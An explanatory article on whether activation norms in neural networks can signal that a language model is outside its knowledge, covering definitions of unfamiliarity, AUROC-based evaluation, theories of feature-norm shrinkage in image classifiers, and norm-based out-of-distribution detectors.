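# Can activation norms tell when a language model is outside its knowledge?

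## What does it mean for a model to be outside its knowledge, and how is a signal of it tested?

A large language model is a neural network that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. It will answer almost any question, including those its training gave it no basis for answering, and its invented answers read as fluently as its correct ones. Researchers have therefore looked inside the network for signs that a question is beyond what it learned. One of the simplest candidates is the activation norm, which measures the overall size of the network's activations, the numbers it computes between input and output. The idea comes from image classifiers, which often produce smaller activations for unfamiliar pictures. If language models did the same, a developer could treat a low norm as a cue to decline the question or look up the answer.

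*Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) compares the questions "When was the player LeBron James born?" and "When was the player Wilson Brown born?" James is a famous basketball player, and Brown does not exist. The questions differ only in the name, a model can answer either with a date, and a reader who had heard of neither man could not tell which date was made up. Any usable difference must be in the network's internal state after it reads the question and before it writes the first token of the answer.

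### Hidden states and their length

The model first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and gives each token a vector, an ordered list of numbers. The vector then passes through a stack of layers. In each layer an attention step brings in information from earlier tokens and a feed-forward step computes something further from the result. Both steps add their output to the vector and leave the old contents in place. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) writes the update as

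h(layer) = h(previous layer) + attention output + feed-forward output

where h is the hidden state, the vector that the model holds for one token at one layer. Many papers call the same vector the residual stream. After the last layer the model rescales the final token's hidden state to a standard size and multiplies it by a matrix, the unembedding, which yields one raw score (a logit) for every token in the vocabulary. A function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities that sum to one. The model picks a token, appends it to the text and continues from there. One run through all the layers is a forward pass.

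By the end of the question, the model has computed a hidden state, which is a vector of numbers, for every token at every layer. The largest Polish-language Bielik model examined in *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (Brzezinka, 2026) has 50 layers and 4,096 numbers in each hidden state, so the last token alone has more than 200,000 numbers. A norm reduces one of these vectors to a single number. For the vector (3, −4, 12), the L1 norm is the sum of the absolute values, 3 + 4 + 12 = 19. The L2 norm is the square root of the summed squares, √(9 + 16 + 144) = 13, which is the vector's geometric length. Here, "activation norm" means the L2 norm unless L1 is specified.

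A norm discards much of the information in a vector. The vectors (−12, 3, 4) and (3, −4, 12) have the same L1 and L2 norms but point in different directions, so neither norm can detect what a network encodes in direction alone. The vector (13, 0, 0) has the same L2 norm as these, 13, but its L1 norm is 13 instead of 19 because all of its activation is in one coordinate. Comparing the two norms thus gives a hint of dispersion, meaning how evenly the activation spreads over the coordinates.

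The researcher must also choose the token at which to measure activations. Brzezinka takes the main measurements at the last token of the whole prompt rather than the last token of the name, where a rare string of letters can disturb the activations for reasons unrelated to knowledge.

### Four conditions that go by one name

"Outside its knowledge" can mean that the input is unlike the model's training data, that the training data contained little about the person or thing in question, that the model lacks one particular fact, or that its answer is wrong. A signal that detects one of these may not detect the others.

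Input unlike a model's training data is called out-of-distribution (OOD), and input like it is called in-distribution (ID). In *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models*, Ren, Luo and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned a summarisation model on BBC news, then tested it on articles from other publishers, which they called near OOD, and on chat dialogues and Reddit stories, which they called far OOD. The model summarised some CNN articles as "All images are copyrighted". The BBC articles give a clear reference for what counts as OOD in this experiment, but nobody can draw such a clear boundary for a general model trained on much of the public web. Both athlete questions would fall on the same side of it, since each is an ordinary English question about a sportsman. The OOD label can be misleading even when the reference is clear. In a translation experiment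 by the same group, legal texts counted as OOD because they came from a different collection, but they shared more of their individual words with the training data than any other test set did, and none of the detection scores identified them as OOD.

Wilson Brown is an unfamiliar entity, meaning that training covered the name little or not at all. A real lower-league player whom few web pages mention is also unfamiliar, so unfamiliarity does not show that a person is invented. Researchers seldom have the full training data, so they estimate coverage in other ways. Brzezinka sorted Polish athletes into famous, obscure and invented, with 42 in each group. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, used monthly Wikipedia page views. Ferrando and colleagues tested the model itself. They labelled an entity known if the model got at least two of its attributes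 right and unknown if it got them all wrong, and they discarded the cases in between. They concede that a model can guess an attribute of an unfamiliar entity correctly, or get the tested attributes wrong for a familiar one. Their labels also make correct answers part of the definition of familiarity, which matters when comparing their results with those of a study that sorts by fame.

A model can recognise a name without having learned the fact being asked about. For example, its training data may have covered LeBron James but not who taught him to read. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes how, in Claude models, recognising a name can suppress the default tendency to decline, so that the model invents a plausible answer. It is hard to establish from a model's outputs that it lacks a fact. In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues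 (2026) propose repeating the question with paraphrases, different instructions and different sampling settings, without adding hints. If any version produces the right answer, they count the fact as accessible. Labels from about ten paraphrases largely agreed with labels from thirty. Further attempts can only move a fact from inaccessible to accessible, so the measured share of inaccessible facts is an upper bound.

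A model can give a wrong answer even when the input is ordinary, the entity is familiar and the model holds the fact. Cheang and colleagues give the example of a model that completes "Barack Obama was born in the city of" with "Chicago". Obama and Chicago appear together so often in training text that the association can outweigh the correct answer, Honolulu. When a model places the unfamiliar "Brenda Johnston" in Portland, it has no such association to draw on. Cheang and colleagues sorted 12,293 answers from LLaMA-3-8B by the popularity of the subject. The model was right 5% of the time in the least popular group and 52% of the time in the most popular group. In the most popular group, 14% of answers were errors that relied on a strong association with the subject, and 34% were errors that did not.

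Other work separates errors of ignorance from errors despite knowledge. *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations* (2024) reports that Llama 3, on the quiz questions of TriviaQA, answered 14,987 correctly, lacked the answer to 7,356, and got 842 wrong although it had the answer. The split varies with the model and the prompt. *HACK* (Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025) tests whether the split reflects a difference inside the network by shifting the model's activations towards factual answers, which should help only where the model has the fact. The shift removed up to 22% of the errors despite knowledge and less than 8% of the errors of ignorance.

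A model can express doubt when it gives a wrong answer, or it can state the answer confidently. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?* (2026) criticises the usual practice of scoring only correctness, which treats these two kinds of error alike. Kim and colleagues found that only 35% of the papers they audited defined hallucination as a confident or plausible error. They also found that detection methods flag openly uncertain responses more often than confident mistakes, so a detector can score well on a test set containing both largely by catching answers that already express doubt.

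### Signals that do not use the model's confidence

The usual methods for judging whether a model is outside its knowledge rely on its output. Output entropy measures how evenly the model spreads probability over the possible next tokens. It is zero when one token has all the probability and grows as the probability spreads across more tokens. Semantic entropy is calculated by sampling several answers to the same question, grouping them by meaning and computing the entropy of the groups. If five samples all give 1984 as James's birth year, the semantic entropy is 0. If five samples give five different years for Brown, it is the natural logarithm of 5, about 1.61. Stated confidence is the model's answer when asked how sure it is, and Simhi and colleagues describe it as often unreliable.

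A confidence-free signal is a score computed from hidden states or other activations, without using output probabilities, repeated sampling or questions to the model about itself. *Fresh in memory* (2025), a study of whether activations encode how recently a model learned something, groups its statistics similarly. It puts the L2 norm, maximum and moments of each activation vector in one group, entropy and other summaries of the logits in another, and statistics that need 20 sampled continuations in a third. A linear probe, a simple classifier that reads one property out of the hidden state, also counts as confidence-free, though it needs labelled examples to learn from, unlike a raw norm. The term describes only how the score is computed, and the score can still be related to the model's confidence because the final hidden state fully determines the next-token probabilities.

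Activation statistics are attractive partly because they take little extra computation. Brzezinka's semantic-entropy baseline needed five generated answers per question and a second language model to group them, while an activation statistic can be computed from the one forward pass the model already makes over the question. It is also available before the first token of the answer, early enough for a system to send the question to a search tool before the user sees a bad reply.

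Output probabilities can also fail as a warning on inputs unlike the training data. Ren and colleagues tested perplexity, which is higher when a model assigns lower probability to the text it has produced. Their summariser, trained on BBC articles, had lower perplexity on articles from CNN and the Daily Mail than on BBC articles, so it appeared more confident on the unfamiliar articles. According to Anthropic, one reason language models invent answers is that training always requires them to guess the next word, whether or not they have any information to base the guess on.

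A signal read at the end of the prompt, before the model answers, cannot reflect whether a particular answer is correct. Two sampled replies to the same question, one right and one wrong, get the same score because they share the same hidden states up to that point.

### How researchers score a detector

As a made-up example, suppose a researcher gives each of ten questions an unfamiliarity score, with higher scores meaning less familiar. If the score comes from a norm that shrinks on unfamiliar input, the researcher flips its sign.

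| Score | Entity | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.92 | unfamiliar | wrong |
| 0.85 | unfamiliar | right, by luck |
| 0.80 | familiar | right |
| 0.74 | unfamiliar | wrong |
| 0.66 | unfamiliar | wrong |
| 0.52 | familiar | wrong |
| 0.41 | unfamiliar | wrong |
| 0.38 | familiar | right |
| 0.30 | familiar | right |
| 0.15 | familiar | wrong |

The standard summary is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that a random positive case scores higher than a random negative one. Here "unfamiliar" is the positive class, and the unfamiliar question scores higher in 21 of the 5 × 5 = 25 pairs, so the AUROC is 0.84. A value of 1.0 is perfect, and 0.5 is no better than guessing. Below 0.5, the negative case scores higher more often than the positive one. Ren and colleagues got an AUROC of 0.424 when they used perplexity to tell CNN and Daily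 Mail articles from BBC ones.

To act on the score, a system needs a threshold. If it flags every question scoring 0.60 or above, it catches four of the five unfamiliar questions and wrongly flags one of the five familiar ones, a false-positive rate of 20%. Many papers fix the detection rate at 95% and report the false-positive rate there. With five unfamiliar questions, reaching 95% requires catching all of them, which lowers the threshold to 0.41 and raises the false-positive rate to 40%.

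Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2023) warn in *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance* that papers disagree about which class is positive. *Out of Distribution Detection for Efficient Continual Learning in Quality Prediction* (2025), for instance, reports the share of OOD cases that the detector wrongly accepts when it accepts 95% of the familiar ones. That share is 60% for the ten scores above, though the abbreviation is the same.

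The choice of label matters even more. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (2022) explains that researchers use the same AUROC formula to evaluate the detection of unusual inputs and the detection of mistakes, and change only what counts as positive. If "wrong answer" becomes the positive class in the table, the wrong answer has the higher score in 12 of the 24 pairs. The same ten scores that gave an AUROC of 0.84 for detecting unfamiliar names then give 0.50 for detecting errors, which is no better than chance.

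A good AUROC also does not supply a threshold that will stay reliable in use, because AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. If a change of topic or question wording added 0.25 to every score, the AUROC would stay at 0.84, but the old threshold of 0.60 would flag three of the five familiar questions instead of one. AUROC also does not reflect how common each class is. If 10 questions in 1,000 concern unfamiliar entities, a detector that catches 80% of them with a 20% false-positive rate raises 8 correct alarms and 198 false ones. *kFolden* (2021), a study of OOD detection in text, recommends the area under the precision-recall curve for very unbalanced data because precision is the fraction of alarms that are correct.

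Humblot-Renaux and colleagues show the threshold problem on real image classifiers. They set one detector's threshold so that it flagged 5% of familiar images as unfamiliar, then used the same threshold on several collections of unfamiliar images. The detector missed 4% of the images in one collection but 51% in another, a set of photographed house numbers, even though its AUROC on that set was 0.90. A second detector, with its threshold set the same way, missed 5% of the house numbers but 14% of the collection on which the first detector did best.

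## Why do image classifiers give unfamiliar inputs smaller features?

An image classifier turns a picture into a vector of internal activations, its features, and computes one logit per class from them. The feature norm is the length of that vector, usually at the last hidden layer before the logits. It tends to be larger for pictures like the training data than for other pictures. *Understanding the Feature Norm for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Park, Chai and colleagues, 2023) traces the use of this difference for detecting out-of-distribution inputs back to 2018. Researchers have since found the same effect in face recognition, where unknown faces get shorter vectors, and in systems that search photographs for a person, where the background gets shorter vectors. Most of them reported the effect without explaining it. The explanation matters because the effect should carry over to language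 models only if they share whatever causes it in classifiers.

The simplest explanation starts from the formula for a logit, which *Block Selection Method for Using Feature Norm in Out-of-distribution Detection* (2022) sets out as

logit of class i = length of the features × length of class i's weight vector × cosine of the angle between them

Suppose a classifier has two classes, each with a weight vector of length 1, and an image's features have a cosine of 0.8 with the right class's vector and 0.2 with the other. Features of length 2 give logits of 1.6 and 0.4, which softmax turns into a 77% probability for the right class. Features of length 10 in the same direction give logits of 8 and 2, which raise that probability to 99.8%. Cross-entropy, the usual training loss, falls as the probability of the right class approaches 1, so a network can lower its loss by making its features longer.

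That explains why training pictures have large feature norms, but the same weights also process unfamiliar pictures and could increase their norms just as much. Park and colleagues also found evidence against this explanation. When they trained a network with weight decay, a penalty that keeps the weights small, its feature norms fell overall during training, but familiar pictures still had clearly larger norms than unfamiliar ones.

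### A classifier hidden in the layer

Their own proposal is that the L1 norm of a layer's features approximates the top logit of a second classifier, which nobody set out to train. The construction begins with a network whose layers each multiply their input by a weight matrix and then replace negative results with zero, an operation called ReLU. For any one picture, this replacement amounts to multiplying some values by 0 and the rest by 1. All the steps between a given layer and the output therefore collapse into a single matrix C:

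logits = C · a

Here a is the vector of features at that layer, and C has one row per class. C generally differs between images, but at the last hidden layer it is the network's final weight matrix. Park and colleagues then replace each positive entry of C with +1 and every other entry with −1. The new matrix, B, defines the hidden classifier, whose logits are B · a.

Their theorem relates these logits to the norm. If b is the row of B for some class, then

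0 ≤ ‖a‖₁ − b · a ≤ ‖a‖∞ × ‖sign(a) − b‖₁

where ‖a‖₁ is the L1 norm, ‖a‖∞ is the largest absolute activation, and sign(a) has +1 for each active neuron and −1 for each inactive one. The left-hand inequality holds because b · a adds up the same activations as the norm does, except that some may enter with a minus sign. The right-hand inequality limits the gap: a neuron can widen it only where its sign in b disagrees with its actual state. If training has brought all the signs into agreement for the correct class, the gap is zero. The norm then equals that class's hidden logit, which must be the largest, since no hidden logit can exceed the norm.

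A made-up layer with four neurons and two classes illustrates the theorem and its limits. Its final weights are (0.8, −0.5, 0.3, 0.1) for "cat" and (−0.6, 0.9, 0.2, −0.4) for "dog". The hidden classifier's rows are the signs of these weights, (1, −1, 1, 1) and (−1, 1, 1, −1).

| Features | L1 norm | Hidden "cat" logit | Hidden "dog" logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 0, 2, 1) | 6 | 6 | −2 |
| (1, 1, 0, 1) | 3 | 1 | −1 |
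| (4, 4, 0, 0) | 8 | 0 | 0 |

The features in the top row could belong to a familiar cat picture. Every sign matches the "cat" row, so the norm and the hidden "cat" logit are both 6. The middle row could be an unfamiliar picture. Its top hidden logit is only 1, and by the theorem the norm can exceed this by at most 1 × 4 = 4, so the norm is at most 5, below the familiar picture's 6. The bottom row shows that the norm can be large even when the hidden classifier scores cat and dog equally. Its norm is 8, larger than for the familiar picture.

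The theorem alone does not guarantee that unfamiliar pictures have small norms. Park and colleagues need two further premises. The first, taken from earlier theoretical work, is that classifiers are less confident on OOD inputs under certain conditions. The second is that the hidden confidence on an unfamiliar picture is so low that the gap cannot make up the difference. Experiments are needed to check whether real networks satisfy both.

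To check the construction, they trained a plain network with five hidden layers on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes such as planes, cats and dogs. Over 200 passes through the data, the hidden classifiers became more accurate and more decisive, while the sign disagreements and the gap between the norm and the top logit shrank. In a larger network, ResNet-18, the top hidden logit separated CIFAR-10 from five other image sets with an average AUROC of 0.94, close to the L1 norm's 0.92.

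The theorem concerns the L1 norm, and its extension to the L2 norm is looser. For a layer of 512 neurons, the L1 norm can be anywhere from 1 to about 22.6 times the L2 norm, depending on how evenly the activation spreads across the neurons. One picture can therefore have a larger L1 norm than another but a smaller L2 norm.

### Labels that mean nothing

If the norm reflects the confidence of a hidden classifier, any task that requires the network to tell its training pictures apart should lead to smaller norms for unfamiliar inputs, whatever the labels mean. Park and colleagues tested this by training a ResNet-18 on the CIFAR-10 photographs under five labelling schemes. They measured how well the L1 norm of the last hidden layer separated CIFAR-10 photographs from pictures in six other collections, first using the training photographs and then using CIFAR-10 photographs the network had never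 seen.

| Labels used in training | Norm separates OOD from training photographs | Norm separates OOD from new CIFAR-10 photographs |
|---|---|---|
| The ten object classes | yes | yes |
| A separate class for each photograph, with altered copies | yes | yes |
| A separate class for each photograph, without copies | yes | no |
| Random, 0 or 1 | yes | no |
| The same label for every photograph | no | no |

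A network trained on photographs randomly labelled 0 or 1 still produced larger feature norms for those photographs than for ones it had not seen. With no rule to learn, it could separate the two labels only by memorising the photographs, so the larger norms did not extend to new photographs of the same kind, such as another cat. They did so only when the members of each class had something in common, either an object category or an original photograph from which they were all copied. When every photograph had the same label, the network had nothing to distinguish and the effect did not appear.

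Under the single label, the neurons settled into nearly the same on-off pattern for every photograph. Under the other four schemes, the patterns varied between photographs, and the norm detected OOD pictures better as this variation increased during training.

These networks also rescaled their final vector to a standard length before computing the logits, so a longer final vector could not raise the probability of any class. The simple account, that training lengthens features to sharpen the probabilities, therefore cannot explain the separation in these networks. Park and colleagues argue that their account still applies, because training on rescaled vectors is equivalent to maximising ordinary logits with a cap on the vectors' lengths.

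In a classifier, then, the feature norm is a form of confidence, even though it is classed as a confidence-free signal. A detector built on the norm should fail on many of the same inputs as the classifier's output confidence, especially strange inputs that happen to activate the features of some class. Park and colleagues acknowledge that this also applies to their own improved score, the negative-aware norm, which takes inactive neurons into account as well.

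### Fading signals and the best constant answer

Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, began with what networks output on unfamiliar inputs and worked back to the features. They define the optimal constant solution as the single answer that would give the lowest average training loss if the network had to ignore its input:

best constant answer = the value f that minimises the average of loss(f, y) over all training labels y

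For a classifier trained with cross-entropy on ten equally common classes, this is a probability of 10% for each class. For a network trained to predict a number with squared error, it is the average label. They hypothesise that predictions drift towards this answer as inputs become less like the training data.

In a classifier, outputs that simply shrink towards zero look similar to outputs that move towards the best constant answer, since equal logits give equal probabilities. To rule out simple shrinkage, Kang and colleagues also trained networks to predict a number and a margin of uncertainty. The best constant answer for such a network has a wide margin. The predicted margin widened as images became more distorted, which shrinkage alone would not produce.

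They tested the hypothesis on eight datasets. The unfamiliar inputs included corrupted photographs, sketches of objects the networks had learned from photographs, skin images from patients in other countries, and blurred faces. To measure how far each test set was from the training data, they trained a small separate model to tell the two apart. A score of 0.5 meant this model did no better than chance, and a score of 1 meant it always succeeded. The higher the score, the closer the original network's predictions came to the best constant answer. This held for both convolutional networks and transformers, and under three losses.

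One of the eight datasets consisted of text. Kang and colleagues trained DistilBERT, a small transformer, to classify Amazon reviews and tested it on reviews by other users. To strengthen the shift, they kept only the test reviews that the model had misclassified. This makes the result hard to interpret, because a classifier tends to be less sure of the cases it gets wrong. The predictions could have moved towards the constant answer because the reviews were difficult, rather than because other users wrote them. The result is also weak evidence about a model that generates text, since DistilBERT only gives each review a single label here.

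They attribute the drift to how a layer transforms the features it receives. The layer multiplies them by its weight matrix W and adds a bias, a set of learned constants that stay the same for every input. Suppose one row of W is (2, 0.1) and its bias is 1. The features (3, 0) give 2 × 3 + 0.1 × 0 + 1 = 7. The features (0, 3) have the same length but give only 2 × 0 + 0.1 × 3 + 1 = 1.3, most of which is the bias. Training shapes the weights and features together, so familiar inputs mostly produce features in directions that the weights amplify. Unfamiliar inputs produce features that point more in other directions, so their signal weakens at each layer until the biases largely determine the output.

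Kang and colleagues checked each step on rotated handwritten digits and on CIFAR-10 photographs with added noise. They measured the squared length of the weighted features, ‖Wφ‖², where φ is the vector entering a layer and W is the layer's weight matrix. In the later layers, this length fell as the rotation or noise increased, and it fell more steeply in deeper layers. The share of φ in the directions that W amplifies most also fell. Finally, they set the input to a late layer to zero so that the biases alone produced the output, which was close to the best constant answer. A larger network trained on ImageNet, a collection of everyday photographs, showed the same trends on sketches and artistic renditions.

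The first of these measurements is taken after the features are multiplied by the weights. A norm taken before the multiplication would be the same for both incoming vectors in the example above, since each has length 3. Kang and colleagues retrained their digit and photograph networks without normalisation, with batch normalisation, which standardises each feature across a group of examples, and with layer normalisation, which standardises the features of each example separately. All three versions showed similar trends. Layer normalisation fixes the overall size of a vector, but the next weight matrix can still produce a small output if the vector points in certain directions, which may be why normalisation did not remove the effect.

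They also prove a version of the mechanism for simplified two-class ReLU networks without normalisation. To separate the training examples by a clear margin, the network must give them large features on average. Gradient descent with very small steps also favours the smallest weights that achieve the margin, and in deep, wide networks this produces weight matrices that transmit little outside a single direction. If the features of unfamiliar inputs have an average length of at most ε along that direction at even one layer, the output's size is at most about a constant times ε plus a term that does not depend on the input. A network with ten or a thousand classes has to transmit more than one direction, so the theorem makes the collapse plausible in practical classifiers but does not establish its size.

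#### Unfamiliar inputs with larger norms

The same mechanism implies that an unfamiliar input's representation will not shrink if the input happens to produce the features that the weights amplify. Adversarial images, which an attacker alters slightly to cause a mistake, are one example. Kang and colleagues found that these images had larger representations than ordinary digits at every layer of the digit classifier, and that the classifier's predictions for them were further from the best constant answer.

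Kang and colleagues found their other exception in a network they had trained to estimate age from photographs of faces. Blurring and impulse noise, which scatters stray pixels over the image, both made the photographs unlike the training data, but blurring reduced the norm at an internal layer and noise increased it. The network also estimated higher ages for the noisy faces. The researchers suspect that it had learned to treat uneven texture as a sign of wrinkles.

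Networks with few inputs and unbounded outputs can instead give unfamiliar inputs larger features. In *Exactness at Inference*, Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026) trained small networks to compute x² from values of x between −3 and 3. Beyond that range, a ReLU network continues in a straight line. With a slope of about 6 at the edge, it would predict 27 for x = 6, where the true value is 36. The prediction and the activations of the hidden units that produce it keep growing with distance from the training range, so the most unfamiliar inputs have the largest features. Rocha and colleagues attribute the reversion to a constant prediction to high-dimensional inputs, normalisation layers and outputs that softmax keeps within bounds, all of which are missing from this example. Language models meet all three conditions, at least formally.

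#### Choosing the constant answer

If a network falls back on a constant answer for unfamiliar inputs, its designer can try to make that answer cautious. Kang and colleagues trained networks to predict the reward for each possible action on a picture. The reward was +1 for naming the right class, −4 for naming a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. With ten equally common classes, the average reward for always naming the same class is (1 − 4 × 9)/10 = −3.5, so the best constant answer ranks abstention first. A network that picks the action with the highest predicted reward should therefore abstain more often as its inputs become less familiar, without anyone computing a norm or setting a threshold.

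The reward-predicting network abstained on unfamiliar images in all four datasets that Kang and colleagues tried, whereas an ordinary classifier almost never abstained. The ordinary classifier had learned which class was most probable, and abstaining was never the correct label, so the constant answer it gave on unfamiliar images put no weight on abstention. The two networks earned similar rewards on familiar images, but the reward-predicting one earned more as the shift grew. Its rewards were also fairly close to those of a benchmark policy that Kang and colleagues had calibrated on the unfamiliar data itself. With these rewards, a policy should answer only if p − 4(1 − p) is above zero, where p is its true chance of being right, which means p must be above 80%.

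### How training frequency lengthens a vector

The explanations so far concern networks that learn from labels or rewards, but self-supervised image models use neither. During training, such a model receives two altered versions of the same photograph, such as two crops, and learns to give them similar output vectors, called embeddings. The usual measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between the embeddings, which ignores their lengths. *On the Importance of Embedding Norms in Self-Supervised Learning* (Draganov, Vadgama and colleagues, 2025) shows that training still affects those lengths.

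Let z be an embedding and φ now the angle between it and its partner. Lengthening or shortening z leaves the cosine unchanged, so the gradient, which gives the direction of fastest change in the loss, has no component along z. It is perpendicular to z, and its size is sin φ/‖z‖. By Pythagoras' theorem, a training step with learning rate γ then gives

‖new z‖² = ‖z‖² + γ² sin² φ/‖z‖²

The added term is never negative, so a step never shortens the embedding. If the partner is at a right angle to the embedding and the learning rate is 1, the embedding (1, 0) moves to (1, 1) and its length grows from 1 to 1.41. The embedding (2, 0) moves to (2, 0.5) and its length grows only from 2 to 2.06. The gradient is still perpendicular to the embedding, and steps are still smaller for longer embeddings, in methods that also push the embeddings of different photographs apart.

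An embedding that receives more updates should therefore end up longer. Draganov and colleagues tested this in a simulation with four classes of artificial data, where the most common class supplied about half of the examples, the next about a quarter, and so on. The average norm rose higher for frequent classes than for rare ones. In a version with balanced classes, embeddings also tended to be longer where many others pointed in similar directions. The norm thus depends on how often training covers similar inputs, even if none is repeated exactly.

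They then trained networks on CIFAR-10 using two widely used self-supervised methods, SimCLR and SimSiam. New photographs from CIFAR-10 had norms only slightly below those of the training photographs, while photographs from CIFAR-100, a similar collection with a hundred other classes, had much smaller norms. When the networks were trained on CIFAR-100 instead, the CIFAR-10 photographs had the much smaller norms. *Out-of-Distribution Detection using Multiple Semantic Label Representations* (2018) had already reported smaller norms for OOD and misclassified pictures in networks trained on cosine distance, but it offered no theory of why.

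Draganov and colleagues also grouped photographs by the norm of their embeddings and classified them by their nearest neighbours, using only the directions of the embeddings. Accuracy rose steadily with the norm. In the CIFAR-10 test set, where about 50 people labelled each photograph, people agreed more on photographs with larger norms. People may disagree about a photograph because it is blurred or ambiguous, even if it shows something common, so the norm cannot measure only how often training covered something.

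The gradient argument also has a gap, because it treats each embedding as a point that training can move freely. A network produces all its embeddings from one shared set of weights, so an update for one photograph shifts the others too. Draganov and colleagues saw SimSiam's embeddings shrink during training even without weight decay, which they attribute to this sharing. The network has never been trained on an unfamiliar photograph, so the norm of that photograph's embedding depends on weights learned from other photographs. Draganov and colleagues leave open whether any mathematical bound connects an embedding's norm with its distance from the training data.

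### What would have to hold in a language model

Even in vision, these mechanisms do not guarantee that unfamiliar inputs get smaller features. *Mahalanobis++* (2025), a study of another type of out-of-distribution (OOD) detector, found feature norms that contradict this basic assumption of norm-based methods. It suggests that such methods may need special training. For a language model, researchers can at least check whether the conditions these explanations depend on hold.

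One condition for the effect is that the training task makes the network tell inputs apart. Next-token prediction does this, since it is classification with cross-entropy over the whole vocabulary. But Park and colleagues' experiment with random labels showed that the training task also determines what counts as familiar, and a language model has to distinguish contexts that are followed by different tokens. The question about the invented Wilson Brown resembles many real questions about athletes' birth dates. A hidden classifier could assign high probability to a date coming next even though the model has no information about him, which would make the norm large.

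The other condition is that the feature vector's length must affect either the output or the gradient. A language model rescales its last hidden state before computing the logits, so that vector's length cannot sharpen the next-token probabilities. This rules out the simplest explanation for language models, but the rescaling does not rule out the others. Draganov and colleagues' models also ignored length in their loss, yet length still came to reflect how well training had covered an input, because it influenced the size of each update.

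Because of the rescaling, it matters where the norm is measured. When Park and colleagues studied a vision transformer, an image model built like a language model, they noted that its output came from a normalisation layer that could cancel the information in the norm. They therefore attached a small extra network, trained it and took their measurements there. An unfamiliar name could also shrink a layer's contribution but leave the hidden state almost as long as before, because each transformer layer only adds to the hidden state.

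A language model's fallback answer may differ as well. After learning from a huge body of text, a language model goes through finetuning, a shorter round of training on examples of the desired behaviour. *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* (Kang, Wallace and colleagues, 2024), a later study with some of the same co-authors, finetuned Llama 2 7B on multiple-choice questions. It measured how unfamiliar each question was by how poorly the model predicted the correct answer before finetuning. The correct answers were spread evenly over A, B, C and D among the familiar questions, but were half B and half C among the unfamiliar ones. On new unfamiliar questions, the finetuned model's predictions moved towards an even split between B and C, matching the unfamiliar finetuning questions rather than the average over all the finetuning data.

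## How well do feature-norm detectors work, and where do they fail?

The simplest norm detector measures the length of an image's features at one layer and flags the image as unfamiliar if the length is below a threshold. In 2022 and 2023, detectors of this kind matched or beat the best alternatives on several image benchmarks. In later work on larger pretrained networks, unfamiliar photographs often had longer features than familiar ones, which would make such a detector fail.

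Most of the benchmarks report a miss rate, which here means the share of unfamiliar images that a detector accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of familiar ones.

### The plain norm and the choice of layer

Most early tests used convolutional networks, which pass a picture through a series of blocks. Each block outputs a stack of grids called channels, and each channel has high values where the picture contains one learned pattern. FeatureNorm, the detector from *Block Selection Method for Using Feature Norm in Out-of-distribution Detection*, sets a block's negative values to zero, computes the L2 norm of each channel and averages the norms.

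The result depends heavily on the block. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, unfamiliar pictures strongly activated the last block, so their norms there overlapped with those of familiar pictures. The block before it separated the two groups well. A developer cannot choose a block by trying each one on unfamiliar pictures, because nobody knows which kinds will turn up in use. FeatureNorm uses scrambled training pictures instead. It cuts each picture into a 3 × 3 grid and shuffles the nine tiles, which destroys the objects but keeps much of the colour and texture. Each block then gets a score:

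block score = average of (norm for the original picture ÷ norm for its scrambled copy)

The detector uses the block with the highest ratio of a picture's norm to its scrambled copy's norm. If one block gives a picture a norm of 12 and its scrambled copy a norm of 10, the ratio is 1.2. A block with norms of 6 and 3 has a ratio of 2, so it is the better choice even though its norms are smaller. The block with the highest ratio was also the best at detecting real unfamiliar pictures. It was the last block in only two of the six networks tested.

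On CIFAR-10, FeatureNorm in a 28-layer WideResNet missed an average of 13.5% of the unfamiliar pictures across six collections. The best competing method missed 28.7%, and the top softmax probability, the most basic measure of confidence, missed 41.5%. On ImageNet, FeatureNorm missed 27.6% in a VGG16 network, compared with 53.5% for the best competing method. In a ResNet-50, it missed 35.5%, while a method that caps unusually large activations missed 31.4%.

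These averages hide large differences between collections. In the ResNet-18, FeatureNorm missed only 7% of photographed house numbers but 63% of the scenes in the Places365 collection. A score computed from the logits missed 44% of those scenes. The norm partly measures how much detail a picture contains, because early blocks respond to edges and so produce a large norm for a busy picture whatever it shows. Deeper blocks respond to objects and can correct for this, but a small network has few deeper blocks.

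The order of operations inside a block also affects how well the detector works. Batch normalisation rescales features using averages from familiar data, so the features of unfamiliar inputs can come out unusually large. A standard ResNet block then adds them directly to its running features. Moving the normalisation to the start of the block reduced the ResNet-18's average miss rate from 25.7% to 21.0%.

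They also combined the selected block's norm with the last block's direction by rescaling the last block's output to the length measured at the selected block. They then computed existing confidence scores from the rescaled output. In the ResNet-18, this lowered the miss rate of one such score, ODIN, from 29.1% to 16.0%, well below FeatureNorm's 25.7%. The last block's directions still helped to identify unfamiliar pictures, even though its lengths were misleading.

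Another response to the layer problem is to use several layers at once. *Mysteries of the Deep* (Meza De la Jara, Rodriguez-Opazo and colleagues, 2025) uses an entropy criterion to select layers with complementary information, without retraining or unfamiliar examples. It reports accuracy gains over earlier training-free methods of up to 10% on far OOD benchmarks and over 7% on near ones.

### Neurons that stay off

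A classifier learns to turn some neurons off for each class as well as to turn others on. The L1 norm registers only the active ones, since an inactive neuron adds zero whether or not it should have been active. Park and colleagues proposed the negative-aware norm to take both into account:

negative-aware norm = ‖a‖₁ / ‖a‖₀

The negative-aware norm divides the L1 norm of the features, ‖a‖₁, by the number of active neurons, ‖a‖₀, which gives the average activation among the active neurons. If a familiar picture produces the features (3, 3, 0, 0, 0, 0) and an unfamiliar one produces (1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1), both have an L1 norm of 6, but their negative-aware norms are 3 and 1.

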